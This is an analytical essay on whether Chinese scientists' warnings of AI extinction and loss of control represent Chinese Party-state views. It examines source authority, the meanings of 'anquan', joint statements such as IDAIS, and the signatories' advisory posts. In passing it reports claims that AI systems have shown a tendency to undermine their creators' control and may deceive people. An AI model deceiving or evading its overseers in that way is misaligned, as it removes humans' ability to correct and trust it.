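# Do Chinese Scientists' Warnings of AI Catastrophe Reflect Party-State Positions?

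## The question and what counts as an official Chinese position

Since 2023, several of China's most prominent scientists and policy scholars have put their names to warnings that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. Three of them come up repeatedly in Western discussions. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for work at American universities and returned to China in 2004, is perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist. Xue Lan is a leading scholar of technology policy who chaired the committee behind the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, was a senior adviser to the 2024 international scientific report on AI safety.

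Foreign governments care about these warnings mainly for what they might reveal about the Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. An agreement to limit the most dangerous systems looks possible if Beijing fears losing control of AI, but much less likely if only some professors do. The hopeful reading is that the scientists' alarm has been influencing the leadership, so that Beijing increasingly fears the same disasters and could help to prevent them. The sceptical reading is that Beijing tolerates the alarm because it gives up little by doing so and the alarm helps China keep a seat in international talks, while "AI safety" in the rules that bind Chinese companies means political control first. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank,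 leans towards the hopeful reading with some reservations. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is in part a sceptical answer to Sheehan.

### The inference in practice

A clear example of this inference comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The July edition of its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page list of quotations from the Chinese government and "prominent figures", which MIRI presents as proof of their desire to coordinate on AI. Seven of the twelve entries record positions of the Chinese state, including a speech by Xi Jinping and the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. Four entries quote scholars. The remaining entry concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association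 (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions whose leaders include Yao and Xue. Within three sentences, that entry moves from the association's view of AI governance to Yao's personal warning of "existential risks".

MIRI identifies each speaker by post and never claims that the professors speak for Beijing. But it groups scholars and officials under one title as a signal "from China", which suggests that they do. This matters because the scholars go further than the officials. In the July list, every mention of extinction or existential risk comes from a scholar.

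At a UN Security Council briefing on AI in July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, called for regulation to stop the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humanity to keep the ability to press a stop button. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who addressed the Council as an expert, said that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Only Zhang was stating China's position, and he did not mention extinction in the passage that MIRI quotes.

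MIRI revised the memo in October 2026. The July edition had introduced a line from Xi's speech by saying he had warned that AI "could escape human control", but in the line itself Xi asks for better measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI cut its description and kept the quotation. The description had some basis, since a call to forestall something implies that it could happen, but it presented an instruction as a prediction. MIRI also corrected CnAISDA's founding date from June to February 2025 and added a passage from a Chinese standards body about AI that improves itself, but it kept the scholars among the officials.

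### Permitting, sharing and acting

The claim that a scientist's warning "reflects" the Party-state's position can mean that the state permits the warning, shares the fear behind it, or acts on that fear, and each of these needs separate evidence.

Permission is the easiest to establish. If a warning stays in print and its author stays in his posts, the state permits it. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, wrote in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) that commentary without official standing shows "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China", and that a later deletion shows that somebody overstepped them. But permission may mean very little. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of three Chinese AI researchers who are less well known abroad, argues that experts have considerable room to speak when the top leadership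 has not yet settled on a view. If so, one would expect a lively Chinese debate about extinction whether the leaders agree with the scientists or have no opinion.

Logogram thinks the warnings are unlikely to be a performance for foreigners, because most of the material in its survey is in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and much of it comes from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. It acknowledges that some experts may speak up partly to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. These points bear on whether the researchers mean what they say, but they are almost no evidence of the Politburo's views.

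To show that the Party-state shares the scientists' fear, we need texts in which its own bodies describe the same danger, preferably texts for a domestic audience, because statements to foreigners also serve other purposes. For example, China might have signed the Bletchley Declaration even if its government had no fear of runaway AI. As Sheehan observes, the declaration placed no new requirements on signatories, and Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Outsiders also cannot check what leaders believe in private. When Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, asked Sheehan what the Party elite understands about AI, he answered that "we don't really know", and that one has to infer from circumstantial evidence whether Yao's message reaches the top leadership.

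Action is easier to observe, and would consist of binding rules, budgets, and institutions that can test a model or hold back its release. In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching for a new or stronger institution devoted to the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), and thought regulators might one day require developers to test for certain risks. Some cases fall in between. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The lab is close to the state and did act, but publishing a framework does not oblige any developer to follow it.

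Accepting one of these claims does not require accepting the others. Leaders who fear loss of control may still race ahead, and Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often invoke an old Party line, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Conversely, a government unworried about extinction could test every model before release purely for censorship, and so build much of the machinery for catching dangerous systems.

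### Which sources speak for the Party-state

Readers of Chinese foreign policy faced this problem long before AI. After Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president in 2016, the Guardian reported in a headline that "state media" had urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The China Project points out that the source was an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market subsidiary of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper.

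Specialists guard against such mistakes with a rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics. The rule is that the authority of an official comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. With Miller's help, Swaine sorted Chinese sources into three grades in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*. Authoritative sources explicitly speak for the regime. Quasi-authoritative sources convey an institution's view indirectly, such as People's Daily articles under the byline Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of the centre". Signed articles and other low-level commentary are non-authoritative, whoever publishes them.

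In 2012 Swaine examined Chinese reactions to the American "pivot" to Asia and found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative statements, against roughly a hundred non-authoritative ones. The authoritative statements were muted and sometimes conciliatory, while the other commentary was more critical. Anyone who counted articles without sorting them by authority would have misjudged Beijing's stated position. Yet Swaine also thought it likely that Chinese leaders sympathised with many of the harsher criticisms, so muted official statements do not prove that leaders disagree with less authoritative commentators.

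Swaine's scheme covers diplomatic commentary, but AI policy also includes laws and technical standards. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk given on behalf of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, Ng arranges that policy in layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Together, the two schemes give roughly the following order, from most to least authoritative.

| Source | What it is evidence of |
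|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi and decisions of the Party's Central Committee | The line that all other bodies must follow, usually in broad terms |
| State Council (cabinet) documents and laws | Settled national policy and, in laws, enforceable duties |
| Ministry rules | What one agency demands of the companies it supervises |
| Foreign Ministry statements | China's position towards other governments, with diplomatic aims mixed in |
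| Standards and frameworks by expert bodies | Technical thinking that officials have cleared for release, often without binding force |
| Party newspapers | The Central Committee's view in a People's Daily editorial; only the author's view in a signed article |
| Scholars speaking for themselves | What the Party-state tolerates |

This order is only approximate. A statement's authority often differs from its legal force. A speech by Xi sets the direction for every ministry but doesn't oblige any company to do anything in particular. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, can keep a model off the market, even though it expresses the view of a single agency. Newspapers are hard to place, since a People's Daily editorial carries far more authority than its row suggests. Specialists also disagree about the Xinhua news agency. *Providing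 “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, puts it in the top tier beside the People's Daily, while Miller told Swaine that commentary by Xinhua's own writers is low-level. Both can be right if Xinhua matters because it carries official texts, not because of its opinions. Zeng's Security Council remarks appeared in the Global Times, which by Miller's rule adds nothing to their authority.

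A phrase counts for more as it moves up this order. In September 2021 the expert committee under Xue included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control" in its ethical norms. This was soft law from a single ministry, and Sheehan cautions that it did not necessarily represent the leadership's view. In October 2023 nearly the same words appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced, and MIRI quotes Xi using them in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. By then more people had accepted the wording, in a system where, as Sheehan notes, several parts of the state compete to lead on AI. Because repeating the leader is safe, lower officials also gained a reason to copy the wording into their own plans.

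The growing use of a phrase does not show what it means. For years senior leaders spoke of keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, rather than the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

### The meanings of *anquan*

The slash in "safe/secure" is there because a single Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety and security. Translators usually have to choose between the two, and the newsletter AI Safety in China points out that the official English text of a major Party decision of July 2024 uses "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security". In AI documents, the word has at least three senses besides the one about sovereign control.

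In official Chinese usage, AI "safety" often means control of content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation of a draft Chinese national standard on generative AI. The translators note that this "safety" standard is mainly about stopping AI systems from producing material the Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. China Media Project describes standards, in force since November 2025, that list 31 safety risks and put violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

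*Anquan* can also mean public safety, as in food or factory safety. The Party's July 2024 decision called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan inferred that the word has this sense here because the clause follows provisions on food and drug safety and on biosafety, in a passage about disasters and emergencies. The decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. So the drafters were probably thinking of large-scale accidents and threats to the public, though they did not specify which ones.

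The scientists have another sense in mind, catastrophic risk, which means harm on the scale of a large disaster or worse, up to human extinction. In September 2026 TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, issued a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In the passage that MIRI quotes, the committee asks whether self-improving AI might develop beyond "human anticipation and control". The framework's title uses the same word, *anquan*, as the censorship standards, and even the phrase "loss of control" has to be read in context. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that one use of the phrase in the previous edition concerned knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting into the wrong hands.

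Foreigners and Chinese can therefore agree on the wording of a statement without agreeing on what it commits them to. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose writer has taken part in unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, describes a striking difference in how the two sides understand "AI safety".

The dispute over a company pledge is about what *anquan* means. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models for *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project replied that ten of the seventeen had contributed to the CAC's content standards, and concluded that the pledge probably reflects the same priorities, with political security first. It also asked three Chinese chatbots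 politically sensitive questions and got evasions or the official line. Those answers show that censorship works, which is consistent with Singer's view. The firms' work on the standards is better evidence, but it shows only that most of the signatories knew the political sense of the word when they signed. A company that has to screen its model for remarks about Taiwan can also worry that the model will deceive its operators.

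## What the Chinese scientists have signed and said

Most of the scientists' joint statements are clearer than the company pledge about which danger their signatories have in mind. They vary in how bad an outcome they describe and how much they demand. Western accounts often group Yao, Xue and Zhang together as having warned of extinction, but of the three, only Zhang was among the first signatories of the best-known extinction statement.

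### The statements of 2023 and 2024

That statement is a single sentence, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it contains no specific measure. In *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center explains that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories at the launch: Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University. The Center's own list also includes Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Zeng had gone further that spring by joining the call to pause giant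 AI experiments, as MIRI notes.

In October 2023 Yao and Zhang, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a page from Russell's research centre, the participants warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". This wording is milder than "extinction", but they also made specific demands. They wanted governments to make developers register models above a certain level of capability and submit to independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its developer should have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately. They also wanted roughly a third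 of AI research budgets to go to safety.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for this first statement, four of them from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Xue did not sign, but he co-authored a paper with much the same message in the same month, so it would be a mistake to read his absence as dissent.

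Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and colleagues published the final version of that paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in Science in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Zhang, Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. They argued that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that unchecked progress could lead to large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. They repeated the demand for a third of research budgets, and wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and halt it if worrying abilities appeared. For Xue in particular, this is stronger evidence than a signature on an open letter, because a co-author takes responsibility for the paper's argument.

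A second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes the signatories' view that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. This time Xue signed, as did Fu Ying, whom the Carnegie Endowment describes as a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Of the 24 signatories on the IDAIS list, 13 came from China, including Fu. The Chinese signatories were no longer all academics. They included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research.

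The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to enforce red lines, including how to tell when a developer has crossed one. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the signatories warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" could have catastrophic outcomes. They wanted countries to agree in advance on how to handle an AI emergency, and developers to back up their safety claims. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for independent research into how outsiders could verify what developers and governments say about their systems.

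### The statements of 2025 and 2026

In Shanghai in July 2025, the IDAIS signatories moved from forecasting risks to citing evidence, saying that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring before and after it. They also wanted an international body to help verify compliance with red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design, so developers would not have to add safety later.

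Two months later a wider campaign took up the red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly, according to its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Several Western research groups organised the call, and Yao, Xue, Zhang and Zeng all signed it. The signatories warned that meaningful human control of AI would become steadily harder to keep. They urged governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026, but did not specify where the red lines should be drawn.

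The most far-reaching demand came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, the American group behind the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them. The statement's list of concerns begins with economic obsolescence, includes the loss of civil liberties, and ends with human extinction.

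The Future of Life Institute's newsletter named Yao and Zhang Peng among almost 65,000 signatories. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Zhang Ya-Qin had also signed. Signing commits people to little. Zhang Peng, for example, runs a company that trains large models, and nothing in the text obliges him to change its plans.

The most recent IDAIS statement, from a meeting in London in April 2026, focuses instead on misuse. The signatories expected that within a year non-state actors with very little capacity of their own would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had, and they said biological misuse was "not far behind". They mention loss of control over autonomous systems only near the end, as part of the "broader set of risks ahead".

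The London demands are unusually concrete. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability above which a model must be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. They want these thresholds set in a legal compact, not left to voluntary promises alone. They also want developers to verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to be required to screen orders. They considered delays especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall such a release. Such delays would be a real burden for China's developers, many of whom release their best models this way.

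The London statement is about terrorists and criminals, whom every government already worries about. The Chinese government's agreement with it would therefore be much weaker evidence that officials fear runaway AI than agreement with the Beijing statement would be.

### Who signed which statement

The table covers the five Chinese figures whose names come up most often.

| Statement | Yao | Xue | Zhang Ya-Qin | Zeng | Fu |
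|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Not at launch | Not at launch | Yes | Yes | Not at launch |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Sources conflict | Yes | Yes |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
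| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Superintelligence ban, October 2025 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

A scientist marked "unconfirmed" may still have signed, because the sources name only some of the signatories. For the superintelligence statement, the sponsor's newsletter and the press named a few famous people out of tens of thousands. For the London statement, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms Yao and Zhang, the two signatories of most interest to the university.

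The records contradict each other only on Venice. IDAIS's list of signatories omits Zhang, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by FAR.AI, the research organisation that helped to set up the series, lists him as a signatory. *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), by Tsinghua AIR, the institute he founded, places him at the meeting. He had signed both earlier IDAIS statements and signed the next two, so a clerical omission seems more likely than a change of mind.

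The other missing signatures don't suggest dissent either. IDAIS statements come out of meetings, and people who don't attend usually don't sign. Zeng is not on the Shanghai list of July 2025, but he signed the Red Lines call that September and supplied a comment for its website. The absence of Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, is more interesting. IDAIS names him as a prominent participant in the Shanghai meeting, yet he is not among the signatories, although two researchers from his lab are. Perhaps the head of a state-backed laboratory has to be more careful than his staff, but there may be a more ordinary explanation.

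### What they say to Chinese audiences

IDAIS publishes its statements in both English and Chinese, which allows a partial check on whether the scientists say one thing to foreigners and another at home. In the most prominently displayed sentences, the warnings are just as strong in Chinese. The Oxford statement still refers to "unacceptable risks" to humanity, and the Beijing statement still contains the comparison with thermonuclear catastrophe. The Venice statement describes AI *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", as a global public good. The Chinese title of the Shanghai statement is much less ambiguous, because it refers to the "alignment and human control" of advanced AI systems.

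The London statement can be compared more closely because Zhang's institute posted the full text in both languages, with the Chinese version headlined *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the Chinese figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Since one figure is lower in Chinese and the other higher, the mismatch looks like careless translation rather than political editing. Some damage from cyberattacks is "now likely" in English and "hard to avoid" in Chinese. The Chinese version keeps the politically delicate parts, including the special responsibility of the United States and China and the warning about loss of control.

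Yao's own remarks are blunter than most of what he has signed. In July 2024, at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual state-backed gathering in Shanghai, he said that "we are going to be eliminated" if nothing is done. Two months later, in Venice, he signed a statement that used the much drier phrase "catastrophic outcomes". In 2025 he warned that once large models are intelligent enough they "will deceive people". MIRI quotes this remark, which matches the theme of the Shanghai statement.

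Yao made his starkest public prediction in China, at the state-supported WAIC, although the event also attracts many foreigners. His speech, the Chinese texts and Logogram's findings about less famous researchers make it hard to argue that the scientists voice alarm only for foreign audiences. Chinese readers can also find the London statement on the website of a leading state university, which strengthens the case that the Party-state permits the warnings.

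### In what capacity they signed

The sponsors usually print each signatory's post beside the name, such as "Dean, Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University" for Xue. The post only identifies the person, though readers may mistake it for an endorsement by the university, or even by the state that runs it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explains that the organisation verified signatures by email or personal contact. That check establishes that Zhang and Zeng really signed, but not whether an employer or a ministry agreed.

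The signatories do not claim to speak for China in any of the statements. In most of them, they address governments from outside, as when those in London "recommend states recognise the common threat". Some IDAIS signatories are also much closer to foreign governments than Yao is to China's. A senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement, but hardly anyone would cite it as Singapore's policy for that reason.

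The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an exception because some Chinese institutions signed it as institutions. Its website has separate forms for individuals and organisations, and the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) among the organisations. Their signatures are more than a professor's private opinion, but perhaps not much more. Zeng heads the Beijing institute, and the call's *Individual Signatories* includes the chairman of the academy and the founder of Z.ai, so each organisation may have signed only because its leader did.

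It is also hard to imagine the Foreign Ministry approving the call as a statement of Chinese policy. Its signatories warn of systematic human rights violations, among other dangers, and they include Audrey Tang, whom the website identifies as Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and objects to nearly anything that treats it as a state. Chinese institutions were able to sign anyway, which suggests either that officials were considerably tolerant or that no senior official was paying attention.

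Some signatories have closer ties to the state than others. The 2025 Shanghai list includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. They are the most likely to have signed with their superiors' knowledge and approval, although their signatures still don't commit the ministry. Fu, a retired diplomat who once held high government office, appears on three IDAIS lists, all without a post. She may have wanted to avoid seeming official, but a few Western signatories have no title either.

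Zhang is an especially unlikely spokesman for the Party-state. His institute describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for scientists who are not Chinese citizens.

Chinese scientific bodies do issue collective statements. On 13 April 2026, four days before the London meeting opened, 16 learned societies published an initiative on AI governance under their own names. All of them belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) describes the initiative as calling for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" system and emphasizing both AI's benefits and the need for security. This language is familiar from Chinese diplomacy, and it is a better guide than Yao's speeches to what Chinese scientific bodies say officially.

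Xue is the hardest of the group to classify. On 30 April 2026 he and Zeng spoke at a public meeting on the existential risks of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account from Xue's own institute, reports that all four speakers thought uncontrollable AI was plausible if nobody addressed the risk. But the remarks it attributes to Xue alone are mostly about policy. He explained how China regulates AI, defended its practice of starting with broad principles and adding targeted rules later, and proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could collaborate on safety. An American listener could easily have taken these remarks for a message from Beijing, although the institute presents the safe-zone proposal as Xue's own.

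## The signatories' advisory posts and what those posts allow

An American could understandably have taken Xue's remarks on Capitol Hill for a message from Beijing. Xue appears to hold more Chinese government advisory posts than any other well-known signatory, and Western writers usually introduce him by them. AI Frontiers calls him "a key adviser to China's powerful State Council". Such introductions suggest that his views are the state's, but the strength of that inference depends on the post. Some posts oblige the holder to advise the government, others are honours for past work, and two of the roles that Western writers cite came from a Canadian professor.

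### Xue Lan and the science ministry's committee

Xue's Chinese biography on the website of his college, Schwarzman College's *薛澜*, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, and a 2026 conference biography from the University of Hong Kong still gives him that title. China's premier appoints these counsellors, who have a duty to research policy questions and send the government their opinions. But they take no part in decisions, and the post isn't specific to AI. Xue also researches public management, science policy and crisis management, and the State Council could consult him on those subjects for years without asking about runaway AI.

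Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) also lists him as convener of the "Public Administration Disciplinary Appraisal Panel of the State Council". According to the Chinese biography, the panel belongs to the State Council's committee on academic degrees, and the "discipline" is public administration as a university subject. The English title sounds grander, and a foreign reader might take the panel for a cabinet body that disciplines officials.

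His most relevant post for AI is chair of an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). English sources give this committee several names, including the National Expert Committee on AI Governance and the National Governance Committee of New Generation AI. Zeng Yi, a member since 2019, places it under MOST in his own list of posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, although "National" might suggest a body above the ministries. The ministry presumably chooses the members.

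*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the committee as a high-level body that helps shape China's AI governance policies. Sheehan is more reserved about its best-known product, the 2021 ethical norms, which he treats as one ministry's soft law. Both descriptions may be right, because a committee can supply a policy's vocabulary without deciding its content. In the year after the norms came out, a different agency, the CAC, issued the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which dealt with online content. As chair, Xue had a large part in writing one ministry's principles, but no obvious say over the rules that companies had to obey.

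Some of Xue's advice is public. He chaired the committee behind the norms and was the lead drafter of "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", which several Chinese institutions published in July 2024. According to Sheehan's summary, the paper asks governments to treat the products of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, as public goods, funding them and sharing them through an international network of safety institutions. Two months later, Xue and the other signatories in Venice also called AI safety a global public good in the title of their statement.

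A government can easily accept this proposal, since it mostly requires money and cooperation. The *Science* paper Xue co-authored two months earlier was much more demanding. If officials later adopted the language of public goods, that would show they had listened to Xue, but not that they had accepted the more alarming part of his message.

Xue also runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. According to Singer and colleagues, the institute makes recommendations on China's domestic AI rules and organises international conferences that include discussions of frontier risks. Advising the government is therefore also part of his university work, although the recommendations are the institute's own.

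In an interview with the People's Daily at the end of July 2026, Xue discussed the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing it. The newsletter Pekingnology drew attention to the interview as China and the United States were reportedly preparing for official talks on AI safety. A People's Daily interview has little official authority, but the editors chose to present the subject to Chinese readers and chose Xue to explain it. They evidently regard him as a reliable voice on AI risk, which is somewhat more than tolerating him.

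### Andrew Yao and the letter from Xi

Yao's standing, by contrast, is academic. He is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the dean of two parts of Tsinghua, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of AI. The institute runs the Yao Class, a highly selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded some of China's leading AI start-ups. These posts give him prestige and a large influence over who builds Chinese AI, but none is a government advisory post. Singer and colleagues mention no such post in their profile of him. Sheehan writes that Yao's word "carries significant weight in academic and policy circles" but doesn't identify a body through which Yao advises anyone.

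The best evidence that China's top leadership favours Yao is a public letter Xi Jinping sent him in June 2024, which Singer and colleagues cite in the profile. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Xi was replying to a letter in which Yao described his two decades of training students and doing research at Tsinghua and expressed his determination to contribute to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation".

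The full Chinese text of Xi's reply to Yao, *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信* (2024), is a few sentences long and dated 11 June. Xi praises Yao for turning his patriotism into service to the country and for his achievements in teaching and research. He asks Yao to keep exploring ways for China to train its own innovative talent, to promote work across disciplines and at the frontier of science, and to help China become self-reliant in science and technology. He does not mention AI or any kind of risk.

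Yao's public reaction covered the same subjects. Zhao (2024), in *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*, reported in the state-run China Daily that Yao was "extremely excited" and would do more to nurture top talent and promote interdisciplinary innovation. Yao is also a strong example for a leader who wants Chinese scientists abroad to come home, since he returned from the United States and, as Ling reported in the South China Morning Post, later gave up his American citizenship.

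Yao had already signed two IDAIS statements when Xi sent him the public letter, and had published the paper in *Science* only weeks earlier. Xi's staff very likely knew at least some of this when they prepared the letter. Yao's warnings had clearly not lost him the leadership's favour. Less than a month after the letter, he made his starkest public prediction at the World AI Conference.

Xi's letter may have led officials to listen to Yao more carefully, on AI risk as well as on education, because they notice whom Xi praises. But the letter is not evidence that Xi agreed with Yao about extinction. If anything, Xi was asking him to help China advance faster.

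### Zhang Ya-Qin

The case is weaker still for Zhang. He is a former president of Baidu and the founder of a research institute at Tsinghua, and writers on Chinese AI policy describe him in roughly those terms. Sheehan calls him a leading Chinese scientist and mentions no government role. Singer and colleagues do not include him in their profiles of the people who built China's counterpart to a safety institute, and AI Frontiers does not name him among that body's leaders.

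Zhang may well sit on a Chinese advisory body, since there are many and some are obscure. But anyone who cites his signature as a sign of Beijing's views would need to identify such a post and show that it relates to AI risk. His years at Baidu are not a substitute for such a post because, as Sheehan notes, Chinese business leaders are less able than academics to shape public debates on policy.

### Zeng Yi and Fu Ying

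Zeng is a useful comparison because he holds an official advisory post and has given some of the starkest warnings. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and sits on the MOST committee under Xue. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as a board member of an AI ethics sub-committee and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Singer and colleagues compare the Beijing institute to a national AI safety institute, but at the municipal level, and believe it evaluates Chinese models.

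Most of Zeng's other posts are international. He has advised the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and he co-chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a China-based body on internet governance. In March 2026 he presented that committee with a draft outline for a report on understanding and governing the risks of frontier AI (World Internet Conference, 2026). So Chinese institutions clearly ask Zeng about frontier risks in particular.

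Zeng's advisory work did not make him a government spokesman. He was already a member of the MOST committee in July 2023, when he warned the UN Security Council of human extinction, but China's ambassador stated the country's position.

Fu's connection to the state is mostly in the past. She is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and, according to Singer and colleagues, one of the highest-ranking women in the ministry's history. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held dialogues with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led the development of AI principles, including that AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable. AI Frontiers describes her as the main public voice of CnAISDA.

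As a former vice minister, Fu has no duty to advise the government and no right to speak for it, but she knows better than any computer scientist what the Foreign Ministry would find embarrassing. When she signed the Beijing statement, she presumably judged that a warning of existential risk would cause no trouble. Her signature is therefore better evidence than Yao's that the warnings fall within accepted bounds. Her career doesn't show whether her former colleagues share her concern.

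### Nominated by Beijing or invited by Bengio

The International AI Safety Report shows how easily the different capacities in which scientists serve can be confused. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Three prominent Chinese signatories had formal roles in the first edition, but only one of them represented China. Singer and colleagues write that "three top Chinese scientists" helped to oversee it.

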